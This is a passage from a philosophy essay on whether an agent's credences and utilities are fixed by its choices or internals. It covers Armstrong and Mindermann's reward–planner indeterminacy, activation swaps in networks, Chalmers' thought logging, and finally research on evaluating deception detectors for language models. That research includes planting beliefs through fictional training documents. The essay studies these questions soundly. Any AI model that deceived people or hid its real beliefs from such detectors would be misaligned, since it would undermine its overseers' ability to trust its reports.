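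Other theorists have supplied more information. James Joyce adds facts about which of two things a person thinks more likely, but those facts are part of what the interpreter was trying to find out. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, someone might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. An interpreter can offer Karla chicken with wine or beef with beer, but her choice would not reveal her preference between the conditionals.

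Elliott objects that Lewis never relied on these theorems. On Elliott's reading, Lewis's interpreter also considers what Karl would have done if he had received different evidence, and what the same inner states do in other people. For example, someone can be afraid of clowns because they are disposed to run from them, even if they never meet one. But Elliott agrees that preferences do not, in general, determine credences and utilities. The trilemma is therefore a strong argument against an interpreter who knows only the agent's preferences, and a weaker one against an interpreter who can also examine the agent's internals. The second interpreter still has to decide which internal state is the credence.

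### Planners and rewards

So far we have assumed that the agent chooses rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and found that even less is determined. They start from a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation. They try to split it into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes.

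Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every possible reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. For example, a mouse that always goes to the cheese fits all of these descriptions:

- It wants cheese and plans well.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces this route whatever the reward.
- It wants to make each move for its own sake, and always makes the move it wants most at that moment.
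- It wants to avoid cheese, and its planner always does the worst it can.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't reject the strange descriptions as more complicated when complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Describing the mouse as wanting nothing, or as wanting each move it makes, takes little more than describing the policy itself, so these are among the simplest descriptions available. Describing the mouse as wanting to avoid cheese adds only two minus signs to the ordinary description, one for the reward and one for the planner. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that makes any chosen description very short.

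They also argue, without proving it, that the description we would accept for a human is more complicated than the strange ones. Among other things, it would have to specify how much an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

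Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs use only what the agent does and ignore how it computes its actions. Swaps intervene on that computation, so they can rule out some of the descriptions. If swapping in one variable reliably sends the mouse to whatever the source mouse was seeking, we can rule out a planner that produces the same route for every value of that variable. But swaps can't rule out the description with two minus signs. In that description, a source mouse that we took to want the bell wants to avoid it, and the planner does the worst it can, so the predictions are the same for every swap. This is a version of the label symmetry we saw with the cheese and the bell.

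### What the internals add

Realists hold that beliefs and desires are inner states that cause behavior, and that there is a fact about which ones an agent has. Byrne's *Interpretivism* defines interpretivism as the claim that someone believes something exactly when an ideal, suitably informed interpreter would attribute that belief to them. Byrne finds this view in Davidson and Dennett, but not in Lewis, who called himself a realist. Byrne also allows that the interpreter might need to know some facts about a person's internals, such as whether the person is a hollow shell that someone controls from Mars.

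Suppose one place in a network changes with evidence about the two states and affects every bet on them. Another place changes with instructions about the prizes and affects how hard the agent works for each. An experimenter can swap either place without changing the other. The realist concludes from these swaps that the network's credences are in the first place and its utilities are in the second, and that any other description is wrong, even if it predicts the same choices.

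The interpretivist replies that these facts still don't determine what the states are about. Pautz (2021) illustrates the problem in discussing J. R. G. Williams's interpretationist theory. Sally, an early human without language, sees a tomato and picks it. Two separate states in her brain produce this action, one functioning as a belief and the other as a desire. We would naturally interpret them as "a tomato is there" and "I will eat a tomato". But "a chunk of mud is there" and "I will eat a chunk of mud" would explain her action equally well. Williams rules out the mud interpretation by adding a principle that the correct interpretation makes Sally respond to her reasons, and she has good reason to believe a tomato is in front of her.

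A realist could say instead that the first state is about tomatoes because tomatoes cause it. This seems right, but it is also a principle for assigning content. It helps less with the desire, because Sally might have that desire when there is no tomato around.

### Two networks that choose alike

We can test both positions on the earlier example. Suppose a network stores its credences in one place and its utilities in another, multiplies them, and always picks the act with the higher total. The first place holds 0.5 and 0.5, and the second holds 10 and 6. In one test, the experimenter swaps in credences from a run with evidence for the second state. In another, they swap in a lower value for *f*'s prize. The table compares the plain reading of the stored numbers with the rescaled one.

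| Test | Plain reading | Values of *f* and *g* | Rescaled reading | Values of *f* and *g* | Choice on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | credences 0.5 and 0.5, utilities 10 and 6 | 5 and 3 | credences 0.2 and 0.8, utilities 25 and 3.75 | 5 and 3 | *f* |
| New credences | credences 0.2 and 0.8, utilities 10 and 6 | 2 and 4.8 | credences 0.06 and 0.94, utilities 25 and 3.75 | 1.5 and 3.5 | *g* |
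| New value for *f*'s prize | credences 0.5 and 0.5, utilities 4 and 6 | 2 and 3 | credences 0.2 and 0.8, utilities 10 and 3.75 | 2 and 3 | *g* |

The rescaled reading predicts the right choice every time, and would for any other swap of these numbers. The swaps show that the network has two separate factors, and its response to evidence suggests which of them is the credence. But the swaps don't determine what probability the network assigns to each state.

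The realist has two good replies. First, the network may store a single value for a prize and use it in whichever state the prize appears, so that swapping that one number changes what the prize is worth in both states. On the rescaled reading, the same number would have to stand for two different utilities, 25 in the first state and 6.25 in the second. Finding such a value would come close to finding state independence inside the network. Second, the network may use its credences for something other than choosing, such as answering questions about probability. Suppose it answers "one half" when asked how likely the first state is, and swapping the credences changes the answer to match. On the rescaled reading, all these answers would have to be mistaken or insincere.

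An interpretivist can accept both findings and correctly point out that we are still being charitable, because we prefer a reading on which one number has one meaning and the agent's answers are true. But this charity is modest. Experimenters need much the same preference to rule out unrestricted alignment maps, and it doesn't require a view on whether anyone could want something as strange as mud.

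A network could store only the products, 5 for *f* and 3 for *g*. It might have learned them by trying each act many times and averaging the results, without recording how often each state occurred. This network has no credence to swap. If the value of *f* falls to 2, the first state may have become less common or the prize may have become less valuable, but the network stores 2 in both cases.

On the realist view, this network has a value for each act, but it has neither a credence of 0.5 nor one of 0.2. Lewis left room for such cases by assigning content to an agent's whole system of beliefs and desires. Elliott quotes Lewis as saying, "Maybe it divides into contentful snippets, maybe not."

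An interpretivist could more generously give the network a credence. If the first state occurred in half of the training runs, charity favors a credence of 0.5, which makes *f*'s prize worth 10. But an agent with those credences and utilities could do something the network can't. If it learned that the first state's probability was now 0.2, it would lower the value of *f* to 2, raise the value of *g* to 4.8, and switch to *g*. The network with stored products would keep choosing *f* until it had experienced enough new results. An interpretivist who, like Lewis, asks what an agent would do with different evidence should therefore hesitate to give the network a credence.

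The two networks make the same choices only as long as nothing changes. We can also imagine two agents that differ inside but would behave alike in every situation. Pautz argues that such hidden differences should not determine whether someone has beliefs. In one of Pautz's examples, a creature switches every hour between a brain with a distinct state for each belief and a brain without such states, while its experiences and dispositions stay the same. It seems implausible that the creature keeps losing and regaining all its beliefs without noticing. The argument is reasonable for humans and animals, but it relies partly on the creature's experiences, and a network may not have any. The hidden difference also matters to an engineer, who can correct a mistaken credence in one network without changing its goals, but not in the other.

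### Logging an agent's thoughts

Chalmers proposes thought logging, a much larger project than testing one variable. A second system would take the algorithmic facts about an AI system and relevant facts about its environment, and produce a log of the AI system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. A sample log for a chess player lists the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A complete log may be impossible because a system could have infinitely many beliefs, so Chalmers suggests recording only the active or most important ones.

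A player that wanted to lose, and judged that moving the queen to f8 would lose, would make the same move. Someone who saw only the moves could write either log. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, raises this kind of problem for the whole project. It argues that if an agent's attitudes are whatever best rationalizes its behavior and internal organization, then several incompatible sets of attitudes may do so equally well. There may be no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to record, and a log's contents would depend on the interpreter's earlier choices. It concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or justify constraints strict enough to select a single interpretation.

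This is a fair challenge, but rejecting interpretivism would not be enough. A realist still needs a rule for getting from stored numbers to credences, and the rescaled reading shows that causes and effects alone can allow more than one such rule. The constraints may not need to be very strict, though. If a network stores its credences and utilities separately and reports its credences, the modest preference for a single meaning and true answers would be enough to fill in the log. If it stores only their products, the log should record a value of 5 for *f* and leave the credence blank.

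### Missing evidence and missing facts

A blank entry in a log may mean that researchers have not yet found the evidence, or that there is nothing to find. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine, whose work inspired Davidson's, argued that the second is true of meaning. In his example, a translator hears someone say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could refer to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits, which are present whenever rabbits are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Quine thought there was no fact about which translation is correct, rather than a fact that the translator lacks the skill or tools to find.

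Davidson thought this kind of indeterminacy was as harmless as the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The comparison works for some changes, such as doubling every utility, which alters nothing of interest, but not for the trade-off between credence and utility. Converting Fahrenheit to Celsius never changes which of two days was warmer, but the rescaling of credence and utility makes one of two equally likely states four times as likely as the other.

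With a network, we can sometimes tell whether a question is unsettled because we lack evidence or because there is no fact to find. If an experimenter has not yet checked whether the network uses one stored value for a prize in both states, or whether its credences affect its answers, more swaps may help. If two descriptions agree about every activation and about its causes and effects, more swaps cannot decide between them. Realists and interpretivists can then disagree only about whether some further principle makes one description correct.

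Much of the uncertainty about language models seems due to missing evidence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) write in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that knowing any two of beliefs, desires and actions often lets us predict the third. With animals, we can usually guess the desires, such as to feed or to flee, and infer the beliefs from the actions. With language models, we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs. The models' beliefs also change easily with context, and it can be hard to tell a changed belief from role-play. In a plain conversation, a model's words are its only actions, so we can't compare what it says with what it does.

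Researchers could try to fix one part of the triad by training a known belief into a model, for example with documents about a fictional world in which some claim is true. But they would still have to check whether the model believed the claim, using the same methods as for any other model. Smith and colleagues suggest that it may help to study agents that take real actions, such as writing software, because these actions can contradict what a model says.

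Some uncertainty may remain even after every swap. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at work and says they left their keycard at home. They may believe it is on the bed, in a cupboard, in a coat pocket, or just somewhere in the bedroom. Several of these propositions could describe the belief equally well, and there may be no deeper fact about which one the person believes.
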